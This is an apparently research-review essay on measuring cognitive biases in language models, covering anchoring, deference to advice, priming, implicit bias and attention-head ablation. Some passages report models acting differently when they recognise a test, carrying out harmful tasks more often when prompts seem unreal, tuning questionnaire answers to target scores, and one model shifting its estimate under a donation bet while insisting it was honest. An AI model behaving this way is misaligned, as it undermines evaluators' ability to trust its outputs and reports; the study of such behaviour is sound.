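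*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of contaminated benchmarks, whose questions or answers appear in training data, concludes that rewording a question reduces the effect of word-for-word memorisation, but that detecting more diffuse memorisation takes new material. A web search found contamination in 18.1 percent of the science and mathematics questions in a popular benchmark, while a test of the models' behaviour put the figure at 55.9 percent. Failing to find an experiment online is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned it.

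Models may also have learned how a test is scored. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires. The models could recall questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model could still do the last two with new questions if it recognised what the questionnaire measured.

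Changing the structure of an experiment is a stronger test than changing its names. A researcher could alter the options so that the usual script leads to one answer and the information in the prompt supports another. If the model still gives the script's answer, invented names alone were not enough to prevent recall.

### Awareness of being tested

Naming an experiment also reveals that the model is being tested, which may change its behaviour whether or not it recalls the experiment. Bose cites earlier research on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. These models refused more requests when they interpreted the situation as an audit and complied more when they interpreted it as a hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal.

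A model can also detect a manipulation and still give a biased answer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studies how models' values affect their answers. In one task, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have and mentions a bet. Under the bet, the user will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second prompt keeps the threshold but swaps the causes. Anchoring on the threshold should affect both estimates about equally, so a difference between them suggests that the donation influenced the answers.

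Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that benefited the good cause. In one example, the estimate had to be below 40 million to benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the bet was an attempt to manipulate its answer and that it should ignore the bet. It then revised its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was being honest.

Awareness of a test may therefore make a model more cautious, as in the audits, or lead it to act out the expected result, as it may have done in Bose's conformity and framing experiments. Comparing named and unnamed prompts cannot show whether a difference comes from this awareness, from recall of the experiment, or from the model treating the word "conformity" as an instruction. Giving the same task different labels would help distinguish these explanations.

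| Label on the conformity task | Model acts out the experiment it recalls | Model responds to being in any study | The word "conformity" acts as an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asch conformity experiment | Conforms | Conforms | Conforms |
| Asch's experiment with lines | Conforms | Conforms | Does not conform |
| Study of anchoring bias | Does not conform | Conforms | Does not conform |

Bose did not test a wrong label like the one in the last row, but lists it among the next experiments to run. The existing results are some evidence against a general response to being in a study, because naming the experiment had little effect on anchoring and none on sunk costs.

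A model may still recognise the test without the label, since five people giving the same wrong answer about a line is a strong clue. When gpt-oss-120B did not conform in the unnamed textbook task, it may have failed to recognise the experiment, or it may have recognised it and answered correctly because nothing in the prompt asked it to take part in a replication.

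## Model experiments that change where information comes from

A cue in a prompt is good evidence only if its source knows something about the answer. Researchers can therefore keep the cue the same, change its stated source to one that knows less, and check whether the model relies on the cue less, much as psychologists did with mood and the weather. One advantage of testing models is that the same model can answer a question under both descriptions without remembering its first attempt.

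The approach is also riskier with models, because instruction-tuned models have learned to do what the user seems to want. A phrase such as "this number is random" gives the model a reason to discount the number as evidence, but it also clearly hints that the user wants the number ignored. A model that follows the hint may show a smaller bias whether the bias came from inference, recall or copying, so a smaller bias does not by itself identify the cause.

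### The same number from two sources

The most direct test of this kind is the experiment in which Jhang attributed the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". It used 50 factual questions, each with a high anchor of 1.5 times the true answer and a low anchor of the true answer divided by 1.5. When the number was random, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower. Jhang calls the difference between the two anchoring indices *source selectivity*:

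source selectivity = index with the reliable source − index with the random generator.

Each index uses logarithms to compare ratios rather than differences. Suppose the true answer is 27 days and the anchors are 40.5 and 18 days. If the model estimates 33 and 22 days when the source is reliable, the index is ln(33 ÷ 22) ÷ ln(40.5 ÷ 18), or 0.50. If it estimates 30 and 24.5 days when the number is random, the index is about 0.25. Source selectivity is the difference between the two indices, about 0.25.

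A model that copies any number in its prompt should have high indices for both the random generator and the reliable source, and a selectivity near zero. A model that uses the number only as evidence should have an index near zero for the random generator and a higher one for the reliable source. A model that can already answer correctly without an anchor may not be influenced by either one, which also gives a selectivity near zero. Jhang notes that this lack of influence would be reasonable, since even the "reliable" figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5. Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret without the two indices.

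The models differed widely in how strongly random numbers influenced their answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95 for random numbers, so it nearly adopted them as its answers. Its selectivity therefore could not exceed about 0.05 unless it overshot the reliable anchors. The index for random numbers was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B, and it was also small for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

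Qwen3-8B's result is hard to explain as an inference from the number's source. Copying explains it better, and another of Jhang's results also fits copying. When the model had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, its anchoring index for random numbers fell to 0.34, as it would if averaging diluted estimates that merely repeated the anchor. But the same change raised gpt-oss-120B's index from 0.04 to 0.20, so it does not reliably reduce anchoring. Jhang did not examine what happened inside either model.

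The low indices are ambiguous too. Owusu and Feldman found that confident models shift their answers less after an anchor, so a low index for random numbers may reflect confidence in the answer rather than discounting of the source. Jhang anticipated this and screened the models on a separate set of questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too many correctly, so Jhang used their anchoring results only descriptively. A low index for random numbers is good evidence of discounting only if the reliable source clearly shifts the same model's answers to the same questions.

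Jhang calls AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues, the most relevant earlier work. It separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and compares several ways of putting an anchor in the prompt. But plausible and irrelevant anchors can differ in more than their source, whereas Jhang used identical numbers.

Even high selectivity could come from following instructions, because "unrelated" and "reliable" come close to telling the model whether to use the number. To test this, a prompt could describe the number as a random pick from published measurements of the quantity being estimated. Any of those measurements would be roughly right, so a model that judges how informative the number is should use it, while a model that only reacts to the word "random" should ignore it.

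Jhang applied similar logic to 32 everyday decisions, asking models to rate how likely one of two options was to be better for someone. One option could be the status quo, a pre-filled default, or the recommendation of an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. Jhang told the models that chance had determined the status quo and the default. The adviser's recommendation moved ratings by more than 5 percentage points in every model, while none of the tests confirmed an effect of the status quo or the default. The models appear to have used evidence sensibly, but they might have followed the default if they had not been told that chance determined it, which Jhang did not test.

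### Irrelevant numbers and earlier scores

A prompt can also make it obvious that a number is irrelevant without saying so. In 2006, Englich and colleagues reported that even experienced legal professionals adjusted the sentences they gave towards random numbers. In one experiment, they produced the number by throwing dice themselves. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapts this experiment for an AI model called Jev. The prompt gave the total of two dice, from 2 to 12, and then described a shoplifting case. The average sentence implied by Jev's answers changed with the total.

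Jev was not simply prone to careless answers. On nine trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, it chose correctly in all 500 runs of each, although it may have seen some of them in training, because six were published items. The prompt did not tell Jev to disregard the dice, so obedience to such an instruction could not have hidden an effect. But the result does not rule out inference, because the person who mentioned the dice might have had a reason, even though a dice roll carries no information about shoplifting. Most manipulations discredit only the process that produced a number, and not the person who decided to include it in the prompt.

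Huang and colleagues also found that irrelevant numbers had less influence than anchors related in meaning to the question. But the two kinds of anchor came with different kinds of question, so relevance may not be the only reason for the difference.

Some cues come from informative sources. Companies use language models to grade the output of other models, and the grading prompt may include the score from an earlier round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that such scores shifted the grades given by seven of eight models, by between 0.09 and 0.71 standard deviations. The experiment used one answer to each of 20 tasks. All the earlier scores were below 4, because answers that passed would not have been graded again. A low earlier score was therefore some evidence that the answer was poor, and lowering the grade in response might have been reasonable.

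The study cannot distinguish this inference from a simple pull towards the number. According to the paper, doing so would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place. If "ticket 2.5" lowered grades as much as "previous score 2.5", the effect would not depend on the number being a score.

The paper also tested a warning on 441 cases from industry, using GPT-4.1. With the warning, the estimated effect of the earlier scores on accuracy was zero, an improvement on the same prompts without the warning. But the 95 percent interval ran from −5.02 to 4.58 percentage points, so a sizeable effect could have remained. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of influence, because the scores could have corrected some grades and made as many others wrong. The paper recommends leaving the scores out where possible and does not recommend any of the prompts it tested for general use.

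Models do not always follow such instructions. Jhang cites an experiment by Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored after being told to ignore the anchor. Such a failure is informative because a model that used the anchor only as a hint about the answer should have been able to ignore it.

### Drawing attention to the number

Researchers can also draw attention to a number without commenting on its source. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a biasing element, such as an anchor. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the answer scale. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do.

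Anchoring scores averaged 0.163, a shift of about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, and were positive in all seven models. Kraishan then added an instruction to the anchored prompts to restate every number before answering. The average score fell by 0.015, or 0.15 points on the same scale. It fell on all five anchoring scenarios and in five of the seven models, but with so few scenarios the result just missed statistical significance (p = .057).

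If the effect is real, it is slight evidence against copying, because restating the anchor puts another copy of it close to the answer, which should have made copying more likely. But the instruction also brought back any other numbers in the scenario, and these could have diluted the anchor's influence. The small change could also be a general effect of restating numbers, because Kraishan compared the restated prompts with neutral prompts that had no such instruction. Adding the instruction to the neutral prompts would settle this.

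Across the six biases Kraishan tested, no model became reliably less biased as it wrote more reasoning, even though longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to identify a number as irrelevant. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, then counted the tokens that the models wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from none to an average of 620 as the limit rose. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit.

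This is evidence against the idea that models anchor only because they answer too quickly. It does not rule out inference, since a model could think at length and still conclude that the number was a hint. The study also provides little evidence about very long reasoning, because even the highest average for a scenario was only about 3,400 tokens. Kraishan contrasts the benefit of restating numbers with the lack of benefit from more reasoning, but the benefit of restating is so small and uncertain that the two results may not differ.

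### Information the model should set aside

Jhang's experiment on hindsight bias shows what can happen when a model tries to ignore information. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Jhang gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely one of the outcomes was. In separate runs, Jhang revealed the outcome and asked the models to reconstruct their predictions from the situation alone. In some of these runs, Jhang also explicitly told the models to set the outcome aside.

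With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all rated the outcome as less likely than when they had not been told what happened. The largest drop was about 4 percentage points, with Gemini at its high reasoning setting. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's ratings by 3.9 points.

A model that ignored the outcome should have given the same rating as before. A lower rating suggests overcorrection, although the model may also have been imitating someone who does not know what happened. Jhang is cautious about the cause because the situations were publicly available, the question about reconstructing a prediction was worded differently, and the original ratings were noisy.

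Correction makes a result of zero hard to interpret. If knowing the outcome raises a rating by 4 points and the instruction lowers it by 4, the model will look unbiased even though both affected the rating. The warning to GPT-4.1 about earlier scores could have canceled out a bias in this way. A true baseline requires preventing the model from seeing the information. Jhang cites work by Brian Christian and Matan Mazor that distinguishes this from telling the model to ignore the information.

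### The model's own answer

Researchers can easily hide a model's earlier answer from it, which is impossible with a person who remembers giving one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, with two options each. A second prompt gave advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 percent, and asked for a final answer. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

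Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer added no information about the city. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

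Two further experiments changed where the information came from. In one, the prompt listed 400 made-up cities with their latitudes, so Gemma did not need stored knowledge of them. In the other, the cities were real, but the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size.

| Experiment | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
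| Real cities, own answer | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Fictitious cities, own answer | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Real cities, answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The experiment with fictitious cities tests whether Gemma kept its answer because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge in the weights. If so, putting the facts in the prompt too should have shrunk the effect. The effect fell only from 19.4 to 16.0 percentage points, which was not a significant change.

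Attributing the answer to another model removed the effect. Seeing its own answer reduced Gemma's changes of mind by 19.4 points. When the answer was attributed to another model, seeing it increased changes of mind by 1.9 points, which is within the range of chance. The interaction contrast is 21.3 points. Simple copying cannot explain this difference, because the answer was visible in both cases.

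The result is not well explained by Gemma using the answer as evidence about the city either, because another model's answer is a second opinion and should count for at least as much as an answer Gemma could produce again by itself. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with its own choices.

However, changing the attribution also changed the task, because a model can contradict itself only if the earlier answer was its own. In most written conversations, a speaker who has just given an answer stands by it, so Gemma may have been continuing the conversation in the most typical way. Inferring what kind of reply fits would then look just like a drive for consistency. Telling the model that a coin toss had determined its first answer would help separate the two explanations, because the answer would still be its own but standing by it would make little sense.

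Kumaran and colleagues also tested copying directly, by asking Gemma which of two numbers was even and then replacing its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for answers it had actually given. It therefore used the question again and did not just repeat the planted answer. But the question was so easy that the correct answer must have been much more probable than the wrong one, and this difference could outweigh a tendency to copy that still matters on harder questions.

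### Advice that contains no evidence

The same experiments show how much weight Gemma gave to advice, compared with what Bayes' theorem recommends. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time chooses A. The probability that B is correct becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63.

The model should be less sure but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma was more likely than not to switch after such advice unless its initial confidence was above 96 percent. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it 1.10 times as much.

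An adviser that is 50 percent accurate is no better than a coin flip, and the prompt stated that 50 percent was chance. Opposing advice from this source should therefore have had no effect. Gemma still switched answers more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 77 percent. Some of those switches would have happened without the advice, because unsure models often give a different answer the second time. But random changes alone are unlikely to produce a switch more than half the time when the model initially favoured its first answer.

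Reasoning about the user explains this more easily than reasoning about the city's latitude. A user who mentions a disagreement and then invites the model to change its answer may seem to want a change. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, but they note that simple deference should also have exaggerated the effect of supporting advice.

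A user can apply this kind of pressure without citing any source. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), users suggested a price and later asked "Are you sure?" about the model's own recommendation. Claude often abandoned its recommendation and adopted the suggested price, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously. The question contains no information about the product or the market, so any effect has to come from how the model interprets the question in the conversation. A model might reasonably respond by checking its work for mistakes, but the question would not justify adopting an implausible price.

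### Essays written by apparent choice

In studies of cognitive consistency, people who argue for a position often move towards it afterwards, especially if they feel they chose to argue for it. Two preregistered experiments tested whether GPT-4o would do the same. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin and then gave its own assessment of him. Its assessments moved in the direction of the essay, and much more so when the prompt appeared to let it choose which essay to write.

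Positive essays should lead to better assessments than negative ones in both conditions, because the model has just filled the prompt with praise or criticism. The additional effect of choice is measured by the interaction contrast, which is the difference between positive and negative essays in the choice condition minus the same difference in the no-choice condition. If the essays are equally strong in both conditions, this subtraction should remove most of the effect of copying from the essay and of recall prompted by its arguments.

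But the offer of a choice is also text in the prompt. If a user tells a model that it is free to choose and the model then writes a favourable essay, the model may treat the essay as its own opinion and continue with an assessment that matches it. GPT-4o may also have reproduced the result of the famous human experiments from its training data. The contrast shows that the wording of the choice matters, but it doesn't show that the model has anything like a self-image to protect.

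Two extra conditions would help separate these explanations. In one, the model would read an essay that another writer had freely chosen to write. If its assessment shifted just as much, the model's own choice would not be needed to produce the shift. In the other, researchers would offer the model the choice and then replace the essay with one of equal length on an unrelated subject, to test whether the offer alone shifts its opinion of Putin.

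### When relying on a cue is reasonable

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether all of these effects should be called biases. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad is cautiously optimistic, arguing that some claimed biases may not exist, others may be poorly defined, and others may be desirable given the model's task. But Thorstad also refuses to explain every bias away, and calls this position "anti-Panglossian", after Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believed that everything was for the best.

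One of Thorstad's case studies is anchoring in code generation, where a model's new code resembles code already in the prompt. This could be reasonable, because a programmer who supplies some code usually wants the new part to fit it. The same defence applies to invented quantities, where the anchor is the only number available. But Bose adds that people rely partly on an anchor when they have partial knowledge, and gpt-oss-120B showed no such partial reliance.

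A model that uses cues reasonably should rely on them more when their source is more informative. Qwen3-8B failed this test because it nearly adopted numbers from a random generator. Gemma followed advisers more often when their stated accuracy was higher, but it also gave way to advisers who were no better than chance.

A model can be wrong to act on an inference even when the inference is sound. A grader that lowers its score because an earlier grader disliked the answer may become more accurate, if the earlier grader was competent. But someone who asks for a second grade usually wants an independent one. If the second grader relies on the first, their agreement will seem like stronger evidence than it is.

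Thorstad accepts that framing effects are real and undesirable. Jhang tested for one with a task that has an exact correct answer. Four models received either the success rates of two groups or the matching failure rates, and had to give the overall chance of success. When the models answered directly, their answers differed between the two wordings by an average of 9.2 percentage points, but the difference disappeared when they wrote out the arithmetic first.

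The direct answers are hard to defend as a sensible reading of the user's hints, because the question was the same and only one answer was correct. But they may not reflect a framing bias in the psychological sense. The version with failure rates requires an extra subtraction from 100, and a model that skips this step will get a different answer even if the negative wording has no effect on it.

Kraishan's scenarios also produced a framing effect in the opposite direction from the human one, with an average score of −0.336. Training to avoid human biases may have made models overcorrect. Kraishan argues that an audit that checks only for the human pattern would miss that these models still change their answers in response to wording that should not matter.

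## Comparing training stages, reasoning settings and models with parts removed

Neuropsychologists give the same tests to patients with different injuries. Researchers can do something similar with language models by keeping the prompts the same and changing the model. They can compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, turn a model's written reasoning on or off, or silence some of its components (called ablation or lesioning).

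Of the three comparisons, only ablation, which removes parts of the model, resembles a brain injury. Instruction tuning adjusts weights throughout the model and can add new behaviors, which violates the assumption of subtractivity, that damage only takes abilities away. Written reasoning gives the model more text to process. If a bias appears in one version and not in the other, the unbiased version may lack whatever causes the bias, or it may have learned to correct it.

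### Repeated words in base and instruction-tuned models

People usually respond faster to a word they have seen recently, an effect psychologists call repetition priming. *Automatic or Controlled?* looks for the same effect in seven base models and eight instruction-tuned ones. Automatic processing should be hard to disrupt, while controlled processing should depend on context.

In the first experiment, the models classified 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances, and the prompt included the earlier words and answers. The measure of priming was how much the log-odds of the correct answer rose after the noun's first appearance.

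By the fourth appearance, the base models had gained between 5.0 and 6.9 in log-odds, where a gain of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150. The number of words between appearances made no detectable difference in these models. Six of the eight instruction-tuned models gained less, between 2.1 and 3.8. In the other two, a Mistral model and the largest Qwen model, repetition made the correct answer less likely. In five of the eight, priming weakened as the number of words between appearances grew, after a correction for multiple tests.

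A second experiment used sentences with many plausible endings, such as one about a man who sees his doctor about his "rash". Base models again gained more from repetition, whatever the distance, and instruction-tuned models gained less as the distance grew. No model showed a reversal, so the evidence for one comes from two models on one task. People who took matched versions of both tests fell in between. Repetition helped them less as the distance grew, but it never harmed them.

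The researchers also replaced the earlier answers in the first experiment with dots, leaving the repeated words visible. This removed about 85 percent of the priming in base models. The study emphasises the remaining priming as a sign of automatic processing. The large reduction matters more for research on bias, because it suggests that base models mostly found and repeated their earlier answer to the same word, which is close to context copying.

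A further test swapped the answer labels partway through, so repeating the old answer would be wrong. Three of the seven base models still did significantly better on words they had seen before, which copying the old label cannot explain. None of the instruction-tuned models showed this benefit.

### Two processes or one scale

When the earlier answers were hidden, average priming was negative in all eight instruction-tuned models and positive in all seven base models. Hiding the answers lowered it by a similar amount in both groups, by about 4.0 in base models (from 4.7 to 0.7) and about 3.6 in instruction-tuned models (from 1.3 to −2.4). The instruction-tuned models fell below zero because they started lower, so these averages can be explained without assuming two kinds of processing.

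The Qwen 2.5 models, which come in four sizes, are harder to fit on one scale. The table gives their priming averaged over distances.

| Model | Earlier answers visible | Earlier answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.5 billion weights | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Base, 14 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, 1.5 billion | 2.9 | −2.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, 3 billion | 2.3 | −4.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7 billion | 1.6 | −4.8 |
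| Instruction-tuned, 14 billion | −2.8 | −0.6 |

Among the instruction-tuned models, both scores fall as size increases from 1.5 to 7 billion weights. From 7 to 14 billion, the first score falls by about 4.5 while the second rises by about 4.2. This is a reversed association, so explaining the results requires more than one latent variable. But the conclusion depends on one model, whose priming with hidden answers ranged from +2.5 at the shortest distance to −3.0 at a longer one. The second variable also may not be controlled processing. *Automatic or Controlled?* acknowledges that later training may simply have taught models to avoid repetition.

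The study also contains something close to a double dissociation. Distance affected priming only in instruction-tuned models, while removing certain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, affected it mainly in base models. The researchers ranked heads by how well their attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted priming, then removed the top ten. Priming fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in a Llama base model and from 5.5 to 1.8 in a Qwen one. Removing ten random heads left it at 6.1 and 5.2. In the instruction-tuned versions, removing the top ten reduced priming by less than 0.2.

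However, attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted priming in instruction-tuned models, so using it to rank heads within one of them would be nearly arbitrary. Removing the base model's ten heads from its instruction-tuned version would be a fairer test. The instruction-tuned versions also showed priming of only about 2 before ablation, roughly what remained in the base models afterward. Tuning may have left the same process in place and reduced its influence. Finally, only the instruction-tuned models received their prompts in a chat format, so the comparison changes the input as well as the training.

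### Reasoning and implicit associations

People who reject a stereotype can still associate the groups and traits it links. Psychologists call this implicit bias, as opposed to the explicit bias that people express openly. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested whether written reasoning changes such associations in language models. In one task, a model labeled each word in a list of career and family words with either "Ben" or "Julia". The score is 1 if every word gets the stereotyped name and 0 if the names are evenly spread.

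The experiment covered 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each per condition.

| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reduction for Claude is more convincing than the one for GPT, because Apsel and Jones turned reasoning on and off in the same Claude model. For GPT, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

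A second experiment used neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model, and in GPT and Claude they became slightly stronger. Together, the experiments show at most a single dissociation, because nothing in the study weakened the non-social associations without weakening the social ones. Even that needs a direct test of the interaction contrast, since the non-social experiment had only one-fifteenth as many runs as the social one.

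The study did not measure explicit social bias, so it cannot show that reasoning reduces implicit bias and spares explicit bias. Adding a standard explicit test might produce a floor effect, because such models already show little explicit bias. Apsel and Jones cite other research in which reasoning increased bias on some explicit measures. Finding that reasoning reduces implicit bias and increases explicit bias in the same models would be stronger evidence that the two measures depend on different things.

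The non-social result counts against the idea that reasoning weakens stored associations in general. The reduction was largest for familiar stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt and men with careers. It was close to zero for skin tone and body weight, where words like "dark" and "thin" have many other uses. This pattern is consistent with the model identifying a stereotype and then correcting its answer. Apsel and Jones consider both this explanation and the alternative that trained values shape the answer from the start. Reading the models' written reasoning could help decide between them.

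### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

Ablation, which removes parts of a model, allows a more direct comparison between recalling facts and using the prompt. In the best-known experiments, a fact the model has stored conflicts with a false statement in the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. A model could answer Warsaw from memory or London from the prompt.

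Because a model's components add their outputs together, the researchers could calculate how much each attention head contributed to the model answering Warsaw rather than London. They picked one head that promoted memorised answers and another that promoted answers from the prompt, then multiplied each head's output by different amounts. In the most successful case, multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 made the model give the prompt's answer 88 percent of the time and the memorised one 4 percent. Getting the model to give the memorised answer more often was harder.

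A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution, which goes further than removing the head. The memory head also promoted geographic information specifically, so it may help with places rather than with memory in general.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) removed groups of attention heads from eight models. Before the removal, an average of 49.7 percent of answers came from memory and 50.3 percent from the prompt. Removing context heads raised the share from memory to 93.7 percent, and removing memory heads raised the share from the prompt to 88.8 percent.

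The two shares are a single measure, since one must fall when the other rises, so these results do not establish a double dissociation, although they resemble one. Two sets of heads that shift the balance between recall and use of the prompt in opposite directions could produce the same numbers. To show that these are separate abilities, researchers would have to test recall when the prompt offers no rival answer, and use of the prompt when the model has no stored answer.

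An answer that matches a model's memory may not come from memory. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts that contained both the true capital and a false one. It answered with the true one 97.6 percent of the time, but their analysis indicated it was copying the answer from the prompt.

Later work challenged the idea that each head has a fixed role. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared one-sentence conflicts with longer passages that made the false claim sound plausible. Two of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the short conflicts had the opposite effect when removed in the longer passages. For one of them, the change in probability was +0.13 in the short conflicts and −0.17 in the longer passages.

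Removing more heads also did not always help more. With the longer passages, the correct answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues explain that what a head does depends on its input from earlier layers, which other removals change. They could still control the models well by selecting only heads whose effects were consistent across types of conflict, so some heads have fairly stable roles.

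Further training can also change how much a model relies on memory rather than the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. Across all six kinds, further training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models, while instruction tuning raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral models. A difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version may therefore not generalise to other models.

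Wording had an even larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Some models also followed the prompt only because they had no memorised answer to recall. The smaller ones could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt gave no conflicting answer.

Unrelated text can also affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment on six models in which a passage on another subject displaced a stored answer in over 60 percent of cases. When Fouilhé and colleagues put unrelated prose between the false statement and the question, the share of answers from the prompt rose from 29 to 93 percent in one Pythia model but often fell in Qwen3 and Ministral models. An experiment on conflicting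 facts therefore needs a comparison prompt with the same amount of unrelated text.

### From factual conflicts to biases

All these experiments used facts, so it is not yet known whether the same heads contribute to biases. There are two reasons to doubt that they do. "The capital of Poland is London" states an answer to the question, but a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on 49 does not. A stereotype is also a loose association between a group and a trait, so a head that helps recall capitals may have nothing to do with it.

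The same attention heads can matter in somewhat different tasks. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines prompts whose worked examples contradict each other. In Qwen3-4B, two such tasks shared 10 of their top 20 late-layer heads for resolving the conflict, but only 4 of their top 20 heads for detecting it. Removing ten of the conflict-resolving heads, selected on one task, improved performance on the other by an average of 3.8 percent across the models tested.

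To extend the test to biases, researchers could select memory heads and context heads using capitals, then remove them during other tasks.

| Task | After removing memory heads | After removing context heads |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a well-known fact with no cue | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Reporting an invented fact from the prompt | No change | Accuracy falls |
| Estimating an invented quantity after an anchor | No change | Anchoring shrinks if it uses these heads |
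| Choosing between two people with no evidence | Stereotyping shrinks if it uses these heads | No change |

The first two rows test for a double dissociation, and the last two test whether it extends to biases. To separate inference from copying, researchers would still have to repeat the anchoring task and tell the model that the number is random. An ablation that removes only copying should not change how the model responds to that statement.

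### General damage that looks selective

Studies that damage language models to imitate human language disorders show how easily such experiments can mislead. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set to zero the 1 percent of a model's weights that mattered most across languages, then tested how well the model's internal values predicted brain activity in people listening to a story. Across six models, the correlation between predicted and actual activity fell by 60 percent.

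The damage was broad. In one Qwen model, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, whereas giving every token in the vocabulary an equal chance would produce only about 150,000. A model this damaged would fail almost any test. Removing the same number of random weights did much less harm, which shows that the chosen weights were important but not what they were for. Lesions of weights that mattered mainly for one language were more informative, because they left the model working and weakened predictions mainly for native speakers of that language.

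A fair comparison needs lesions of matched severity. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five small models and scored their answers for symptoms of aphasia, a language disorder that brain damage can cause. They compared attention components with feed-forward components, which process each token's information separately. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of answers after attention damage and 59.4 percent after feed-forward damage. The mix of symptoms also differed slightly, and it still differed when they matched lesions by layer and severity, or by number of symptoms or answer length.

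In the same study, instruction-tuned models had 81 percent fewer symptoms than base models, but the relative frequency of the symptoms was similar, with an average correlation of 0.86. Larger models were so resistant to damage that removing one component from a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights produced no detectable symptoms. An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, because other components may do the same job.

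### Lesions that fit only one test

Researchers who search thousands of possible lesions for a particular deficit will often find one that produces it on the test they used for the search. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for attention heads whose removal made a model tell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, like someone with a chosen type of aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical, and in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models.

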